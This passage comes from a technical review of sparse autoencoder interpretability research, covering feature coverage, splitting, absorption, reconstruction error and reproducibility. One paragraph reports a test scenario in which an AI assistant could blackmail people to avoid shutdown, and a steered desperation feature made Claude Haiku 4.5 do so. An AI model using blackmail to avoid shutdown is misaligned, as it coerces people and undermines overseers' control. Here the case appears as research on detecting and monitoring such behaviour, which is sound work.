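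The researchers' first example has two features that both seem to stand for green. Both are active when the prompt asks for the colour of grass, and both promote words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second does nothing. The second feature feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes, so the researchers also asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature then changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

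They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that changed the answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text on which it is most active | 0.457 |
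| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Most active text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than chance when given only the text that researchers normally use to describe features. The groups were deliberately hard, but the result is still a problem for any project that labels features from their top examples and then assumes they cause the matching behaviour. Downstream connections helped, though Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest, and ten groups is a small sample.

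They also applied the method to several features related to desperation, in a test scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the desperation features fed into features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that, when turned up, made the model use blackmail.

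*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best set for steering it, and that closely related features with lower scores can work about as well.

*From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge 500 AxBench pairs of concept and feature from Gemma 2 2B, using descriptions of both what activates the feature and what it does to the output. To avoid rewarding a filter for discarding hard cases, the paper averaged steering scores over every possible share of pairs kept. Filtering with the combined descriptions gave an average 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' output score, which did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered average was 0.140 out of 2, so most of the gap between steering and prompting remained even with the better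 filter.

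## Which concepts get a feature and which are missed

A dictionary can lack features for some of a model's concepts, even if every feature it does have matches its description and affects the model's output. Coverage is the share of the model's concepts that have their own feature. Nobody has a complete list of those concepts, so Templeton and colleagues measured coverage on families of concepts that people can list, such as chemical elements and London boroughs.

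### Measuring coverage on Claude 3 Sonnet

For each concept, the team gave Claude a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each feature based on text that activated it. A person judged whether any of the five descriptions identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature represents. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but "especially" Feynman would just pass.

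Claude could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, the team found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

That figure is approximate because the test would miss a borough's feature if it ranked sixth on the last token or had a poor description. It would also count a feature that covers only part of a borough. Still, coverage rose with each larger dictionary, which suggests most of the gaps are real.

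### The frequency rule

Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. To see whether this held more widely, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data. The counts are rough, because a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb.

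For each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a feature rose along an S-shaped curve as the concept became more common. The point where the chance passed 50% was similar in all four categories. It was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

frequency for an even chance ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

When the team multiplied each frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The rule gives these approximate thresholds:

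| Features in the dictionary | Live features | Mentions per billion tokens for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 11.7 million | 85 |

The team speculates that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N live features covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency around 1/N.

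It isn't clear whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on how often it appears in the autoencoder's training data or in Claude's. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Adding documents about London to the autoencoder's data might be enough to produce the missing borough features, but it might not help much if Claude's training data is what matters.

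Which concepts get a feature may also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested several designs on artificial data made from 16,384 known features, with dictionaries of the same size. Training changes such as reviving inactive features and lowering the learning rate towards the end substantially improved how well existing designs recovered the known features. A new method, BeFOND, recovered them better still, including the rare ones. So autoencoders probably miss some rare concepts because of how they are trained, even when the dictionary has room for them.

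### What rarer concepts would cost

By the frequency rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens needs about a billion live features. The 34-million-feature dictionary had about 12 million:

1,000,000,000 / 12,000,000 ≈ 83

If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Learning 83 times as many features would then take 83 times as much text, and training compute, which grows with both, would increase by a factor of 83 × 83, or about 7,000.

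This estimate extends the rule far beyond the largest dictionary tested. It also assumes that the share of dead features stays at 65%, although it rose steeply with dictionary size in the Claude runs. Even at 65%, a billion live features would require nearly three billion in total.

How much text is needed is also uncertain. If it grows as slowly as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 (n^0.65 for n features), compute would grow by a factor of about 1,500. But they measured when reconstruction error levels off, and rare concepts hardly affect that error, so the higher figure seems the better guide here.

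These results cover a single middle layer, and Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding every feature even there. They write that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude itself. They conclude that the field needs far more efficient algorithms, which might use less compute to train each feature or learn rare features from fewer examples.

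### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra features for concepts that a smaller one already covers, rather than for missing ones. The smallest Claude dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. In this process, called feature splitting, several narrower features with similar directions and related meanings replace a broad one.

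Some features in the larger dictionaries do represent concepts missing from smaller ones. In the same neighbourhood of related features, the two larger dictionaries have a group about earthquakes that the smallest lacks. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Leask and colleagues (2025) doubled the size of a dictionary and estimated that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but with fewer features active at a time.

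Splitting reduces the number of active features because a narrow feature can include the direction of the broad concept. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so the direction of a comma feature can cover both "comma" and "punctuation mark". With similar features for full stops and question marks, the autoencoder no longer needs one for punctuation in general. The dictionary then lacks a feature for the general concept, even if the language model uses it.

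The same pressure toward sparsity can merge independent concepts. If red things and triangles often appear together, a single "red triangle" feature gives a sparser representation than separate features for the colour and the shape.

Splitting can be harmless when all the resulting features are easy to find. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the concept "starts with L" has two features, one for capital L and one for lower-case l. Someone looking for words that start with L can use both.

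### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice because a broad feature remains and appears to cover its whole concept, but is inactive on certain examples where a narrower feature is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified the problem by studying the first letters of words, where the right answer is known for every token.

They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few worked examples, followed by a line such as "dog has the first letter:". They saved the residual stream at the word "dog" and trained a linear probe for each letter. Then they looked for the feature whose encoder weights pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. They scored both as detectors of the letter using F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

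F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, matched the probes at identifying first letters. Dictionaries with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high specificity but low sensitivity, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

At layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085 was active on "short" and its variants instead. Its direction had about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity to the probe direction, but its activation on "short" was about five times feature 6510's usual activation. It therefore added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 usually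 does.

Ablation showed that the model was using this part of feature 1085. Ablating the feature lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6 points. No other feature had an effect close to half a point. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and then ablated what was left, the effect almost disappeared.

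### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own feature, both features must be active on the word "short". If the "short" feature instead has the sum of the two directions, that feature can reconstruct the activation by itself. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the second needs only one active feature.

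Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, as long as the narrow concept never appears without the broad one. In their simplest test, the broad concept appeared in 25% of the data and the narrow one in 5%. Without absorption, the two features have an average total strength of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With full absorption, the broad feature is active in only 20% of the data, so the total falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The penalty used for Claude also multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector, which makes the reduction smaller, from 0.30 to about 0.27.

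They also trained autoencoders on artificial data of this kind, with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a narrow concept occurred only together with a broader one, the narrow concept's feature absorbed the broader one. Absorption was milder when the narrow concept occurred alone 5% of the time. The broad feature then had a strength of 1.00 when the broad concept occurred alone and 0.67 when the narrow concept was also present. A larger test with BatchTopK also produced absorption, so the L1 penalty isn't the only cause.

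To measure the problem in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked at words whose first letter a probe identified correctly even though every feature for that letter was inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and was partly aligned with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

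They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in dictionaries with fewer active features and in larger ones, which fits the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases where the broad feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorption. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

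### Training methods that reduce absorption

Matryoshka training, which uses nested dictionaries, removes much of the pressure toward absorption, because a broad early feature can't depend on a narrow later one to cover its exceptions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates absorption with a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names. The matching feature in a dictionary of 1,000 was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature.

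Later methods add a penalty instead of nesting the dictionary. OrtSAE, from 2025, penalises features whose directions are too similar. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also take into account how strong the features are across a whole batch. Their method finds the feature with the most similar direction to each feature, and adds a penalty for the pair:

penalty = (similarity of directions)² × (‖strengths of the first‖ + ‖strengths of the second‖)

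Each list of strengths has one entry per token in the batch, and the bars again mean the length of a list. Unrelated features have nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared similarity keeps the penalty for them close to zero.

Four words that start with S, the last of them "short", show why lengths work better than totals:

| Arrangement | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Total strength | Sum of lengths |
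|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Full absorption | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 3.15 |

An ordinary L1 penalty favours full absorption because it lowers the total strength. The sum of lengths favours separate features but leaves some incentive for absorption. According to Jin and colleagues' formula, the sum is lowest at a small amount of absorption, about 10% for a typical pair in their data.

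They compared the methods on dictionaries of 65,536 features with about 100 active per token, and reported these absorption rates on the first-letter test:

| Training method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| C2R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

All three remedies reduce absorption, and Matryoshka reduces it most on Gemma and Llama. Jin and colleagues write that C2R has the lowest absorption on both of the larger models, but their figures show this only for Qwen, which had little absorption to begin with. The Gemma figures are averages of five runs, and the ranges for C2R and OrtSAE overlap.

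The argument for C2R over Matryoshka is that it reconstructs activations slightly more accurately. On a scale where 1 means that the reconstruction leaves Gemma's predictions unchanged, C2R scored 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960. Training on more text does not replace these methods. After the training text was doubled to a billion tokens, BatchTopK had an absorption rate of 21.5%, no better than before.

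Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the training text instead. They replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "..." before running the text through the language model, to break up words that usually occur together. They combined this with Matryoshka training and used dictionaries of 4,096 features.

On a scale where a higher score means less absorption, masking raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active features per token, but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 with 80. Increasing the number of active features from 20 to 40 without masking raised the score more, to 97.4. Masking is therefore mainly useful when the dictionary has to be very sparse.

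These results all come from the spelling of single words. First letters make a good test because the answers are certain, but the results are weak evidence about whether a feature for deception has similar gaps. Checking that would require reliable labels for deception across many kinds of text.

### Missing features and missing information

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. The London boroughs that lack their own features in Claude's dictionary could be represented in a similar way, by features for London, a part of the city and a local landmark. The information may also be in the reconstruction error, where no feature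 represents it.

Absorption also leaves the information in the model. Although the "starts with S" feature became inactive on "short", the model could still give the first letter because feature 1085 supplied the same direction. But absorption makes it harder to find the concept by looking for a single feature. Someone who monitors a model this way can't conclude that it isn't representing a concept just because the matching feature is inactive or missing.

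The number of concepts a model has is also hard to determine. The coverage test works only for concepts that someone thinks to list, and the frequency rule sets no limit, because there may always be rarer concepts. Feature splitting makes even the listed concepts hard to count, since San Francisco could be one concept or eleven. Templeton and colleagues don't estimate the total and say they wouldn't know how to tell if they had found every feature. They also question whether finding "all the features" is the right way to think about the problem.

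## What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers have two ways to measure how much the reconstruction error matters, and the same dictionary can look nearly complete by one and poor by the other.

### Two measures of the loss

Variance explained compares the reconstruction x̂ with the activation x itself:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. Because the formula squares the distances, the error can be large even when the score is high. At a score of 65%, the error is typically 59% as long as the activation's distance from the average, and at 90% it is 32% as long.

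For the second measure, researchers replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers, and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. The prediction loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A rise of 0.1 means the model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability. In the 2023 test on Pythia-70M, where perplexity went from 25 to 40, the loss rose by 0.47.

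The two measures often move together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when they held the number of active features fixed and changed only the size of the dictionary. But the relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. It may also fail between language models of different sizes. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that at fixed sparsity, variance explained can rise with model size while the damage to predictions gets worse. It attributes the rise to growing variance in the activations, though its results are not a fitted scaling law.

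### What a high score can hide

Missing rare concepts barely lowers variance explained. If each concept appears on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the variance there, a dictionary could miss 10,000 of them and lose only 0.05 percentage points. The missing London boroughs would therefore barely lower the score for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The score can also be dominated by a single direction. In many models, a few entries of the activation are enormous on certain tokens, often the first one in the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Their autoencoders rebuilt that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error was elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

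unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

If the main direction accounts for 90% of the variance (w = 0.9), a dictionary that fully explains that direction but leaves 5% of the total variance unexplained has failed to explain half of the variance outside it. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

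Deleting this direction from Qwen-2.5-7B raised the prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so the model does depend on it. But the direction may carry little information about the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing its strength with the average for that position in the text left the loss unchanged at 2.60.

The figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is probably not as misleading as the one in the Qwen case. If one direction held 99% of the variance and the dictionary rebuilt it well, the score would be at least about 99%. The GPT-4 figures are probably even less misleading, because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length. Delisle and Tan tested one of the same team's GPT-2 dictionaries on both original and rescaled activations. The unexplained share outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained share on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on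 the rescaled ones.

They also tested other released dictionaries, including some from Gemma Scope 2:

| Model and layer | Features | Active per token | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 64K | 60 | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 64K | 62 | 17% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 128K | 58 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 128K | 35 | 32% | 32% |
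| GPT-2, layer 8 | 128K | 32 | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18, without extreme activations | 64K | 100 | 28% | 28% |

Across all twelve Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries tested, the total unexplained share ranged from 5% to 26%, and the unexplained share outside the main direction ranged from 11% to 36%. These figures are recent but cover only the 1-billion-parameter model.

### GPT-4 with a tenth of its compute

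Many papers report the damage to predictions as a share of the worst case:

loss recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction) / (rise in loss with the activation set to zero)

Setting the residual stream to zero raises the model's loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score by comparison. The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues thought this score was misleading and preferred their compute comparison, in which GPT-4 with the same reconstructions performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

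Both figures can be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when the activation is set to zero and to 2.18 when it is replaced with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2%. But language models improve slowly with compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8%, then going from 2.18 to 2.0 takes about ten times the compute.

The compute figure is much easier to interpret, but it is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities suffer most. It also comes from replacing the activations at a single layer, and replacing them at many layers would presumably do more damage.

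Loss recovered is also a poor way to tell dictionaries apart. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it rose only from 0.995 to 0.997 when training data increased from 5 million randomly chosen tokens to 500 million, while a score for avoiding feature absorption fell from 0.902 to 0.788. These dictionaries had well over a thousand active features per token, which makes an accurate reconstruction unusually easy.

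Nobody seems to have published a compute figure for a newer production model. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues plot the rise in loss without converting it to compute. They write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of dictionary quality, and they list as an open problem how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

They also gave a few of their dictionaries a short extra round of training that targets the damage to predictions:

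L = (‖x − x̂‖² + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

KL measures how far the model's predictions with the reconstruction are from its normal predictions. The researcher chooses β, the weight on this term, and α rescales the term to the same size as the reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan instead removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44%. It also cut the error outside that direction by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

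### Is the error worse than random noise?

If the error were harmless noise, replacing it with random noise of the same size should make little difference. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this by replacing each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the activation, then comparing the effects on the model's predictions. At every layer, the reconstructions did about 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as the random points.

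Random noise may be too easy a comparison, though. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two follow-up studies that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. The gap then disappeared. A plausible explanation is that models tolerate changes in directions along which real activations rarely vary. If so, the reconstruction error does about as much harm as any realistic change of the same size, so it still can't be ignored.

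### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 150,000 tokens to fit a linear map from each activation to its error and tested the map on another 97,000.

The map is linear because features missing from the dictionary should leave an error that can be predicted linearly from the activation x. If the dictionary lacks a concept whose direction d is perpendicular to all the others, the error is f × d, where f is the concept's strength. Since f is the dot product of x and d, a fixed linear rule recovers the error from x.

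The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if that were the only cause, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual figure was about 0.5. The size of the error was even more predictable than its direction. Larger and smaller dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

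The rest of the error, which no linear map could predict, is more worrying. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries of the same sparsity grew, while the linear error shrank. If this trend continues, adding features will never remove the nonlinear error. In some other layers, it fell slightly as the dictionaries grew, and it also fell when more features were active per token.

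Several tests suggest that this nonlinear error differs in kind from missing features. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are small, so the split is probably not clean. Both parts hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part matters too.

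Engels and colleagues found that a better encoder reduced the error only slightly. They kept the dictionary's directions but used a slower search to choose the features and their strengths for each activation. The total error fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the model helped a little more, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

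All of these results come from models of up to 9 billion parameters, and none seems to have been replicated on a production model. The closest evidence is the error floor in the GPT-4 scaling laws. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possible causes for such failures. The autoencoders may be poorly trained or need more active features, part of the signal may be too dense for a sparse dictionary, or the basic assumptions may be wrong.

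### Concepts on a circle or a curve

The assumption most often doubted is that each concept has a single direction. Engels and colleagues had earlier found circular representations in two open models, Mistral and Llama, including one for the days of the week.

If a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart. With Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at 51 and Sunday at −51, so they have the same horizontal coordinate and a second coordinate is needed to tell them apart. Adding two days is always a rotation of about 103 degrees. A dictionary could give each day its own feature with an accurate description, but the list of seven features would not show that the days form a cycle or that a rotation moves from one to the next.

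*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where each line will break in text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters the current line already has, although its input is tokens with no character counts attached.

The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, and a separate dimension for each count, which would require 150 dimensions.

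Replacing the count within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. The curve also simplifies part of the computation. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count to line up, with a slight offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the line is almost full.

A dictionary of 10 million features represents this curve with ten features, each active over a range of character counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The ten features reconstruct the curve closely, but with small kinks near each feature's direction.

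The dictionary captured the concept but split one variable into ten features, which also fragments the account of how the model compares counts. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They still credit the features with the discovery, because their first attempts with probes and direct edits failed. Reading the top examples wasn't enough to distinguish many of the features, so the team had to test them on synthetic text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found the same difficulty in open models, where automatic descriptions of such features often missed their role in counting.

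### Could curves use up the dictionary?

A worse possibility is that a larger dictionary keeps dividing a curve into finer pieces instead of learning new concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. As they added features, each feature covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly. The loss stopped improving only after dozens of features had been used on the circle.

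They then treated training as a problem of dividing N features among many concepts. If concept i occurs with frequency p_i and gets n_i features, training minimises

Σ p_i L(n_i)

where L(n) is the loss that remains on a concept with n features. If every concept is a single direction, the first feature removes all the loss that can be removed, so the best plan is one feature for each of the N most common concepts. For curved concepts, the loss may instead fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose also that the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). When β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that get any feature grows only as

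N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a hundred times as many features cover only about 25 times as many concepts. A single common curve can cause this problem. In a simulation with one such curve, where all the other concepts were single directions, 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

The scaling curve would not show this problem. The total loss would still fall as a smooth power law, in proportion to N^(−β), but most of the improvement would come from reconstructing familiar curves more finely. A team that used the scaling curve to choose a dictionary size could spend most of its compute on that finer reconstruction.

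Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. The loss improved gradually on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as a concept's strength usually does from token to token in real models, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension.

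Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, but few features had a near-duplicate. In the dictionary they examined most closely, each live feature in the closest pairs had a dead feature as its nearest neighbour, and many of the live features responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to divide a curve among these features and then dropped one of each pair.

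Runaway division also looks unlikely for the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into features with very similar ranges, although some features also split according to line width. If ten features can rebuild such a curve with only small kinks, curves like it probably contribute little to the nonlinear error, and most of that error still needs another explanation.

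## Whether features are reproducible and benchmarks reliable

Templeton and colleagues could not check the features they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet against a correct answer, because nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses. They name this lack of a ground truth as a basic limitation of their work. The training loss is only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret.

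A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately with few active features and still be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token. It could have a separate feature for every possible activation, so its reconstructions would be perfect, but it would explain nothing. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks, and the simplest is to train the same autoencoder twice.

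### Same data, different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, had 32,768 features, and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other dictionary and maximizes the pairs' average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

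By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

The descriptions of the unmatched features scored lower on average, but some scored well. One feature, active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of longer words. A single training run evidently misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

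Agreement was lower for dictionaries that were larger or had more active features, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier work had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published such a test for the large dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The result is hard to predict because those dictionaries are much larger but were also trained on a lot of text.

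These results weaken the hope that a dictionary lists the features a model really uses and could therefore be searched for signs of dishonesty. The evidence about individual features still holds. Clamping the addition feature made Claude add, even if a second run would have divided addition differently.

### Complete and indivisible units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The seed experiments concern uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity, mostly on GPT-2 Small.

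Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Features with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

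A dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary. New features kept appearing as the dictionary size doubled four times, from 768 to 12,288.

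Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

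The evidence against completeness is the stronger of the two. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may well contain something the listed parts don't. Still, a larger dictionary evidently differs from a smaller one in more than its level of detail. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They don't know whether canonical units exist, and they didn't test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

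### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Two dictionaries may contain different features and both be valid. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a definitive list of features. They also point out that if some concepts don't lie along single directions, different runs may approximate them differently. On the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, one run might produce features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and another for 40 to 60 and 50 to 70.

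*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Gerasimov et al., 2026) reports that the features that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These features cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds, so different runs seem to divide the same subspaces into different features.

*Diminishing Returns*, from October 2026, shows how far good performance and stable features can come apart. Even with 5 million training tokens, reconstruction and probing scores were often close to those of a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, but the individual features were not:

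| Gemma 2 2B dictionary | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also at least 0.7 similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Matched features could also have quite different meanings. One feature from a 5-million-token dictionary responded to medical topics, while its match in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code. Even these figures may overstate reproducibility, because two of the three published example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

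The paper also includes a proof that two dictionaries eventually converge with more data. But the proof assumes that the loss has a single best set of features, which the seed experiments call into question. A small training run may be enough if only good reconstructions are needed, but anyone who publishes a claim about one feature should check that it reappears in another training run.

Some training methods raise agreement. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from how a feature's encoder weights e relate to its decoder direction d. Suppose an activation is just αd, a single feature at strength α. Ignoring the offsets, the autoencoder returns

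(e · αd) d = α (e · d) d

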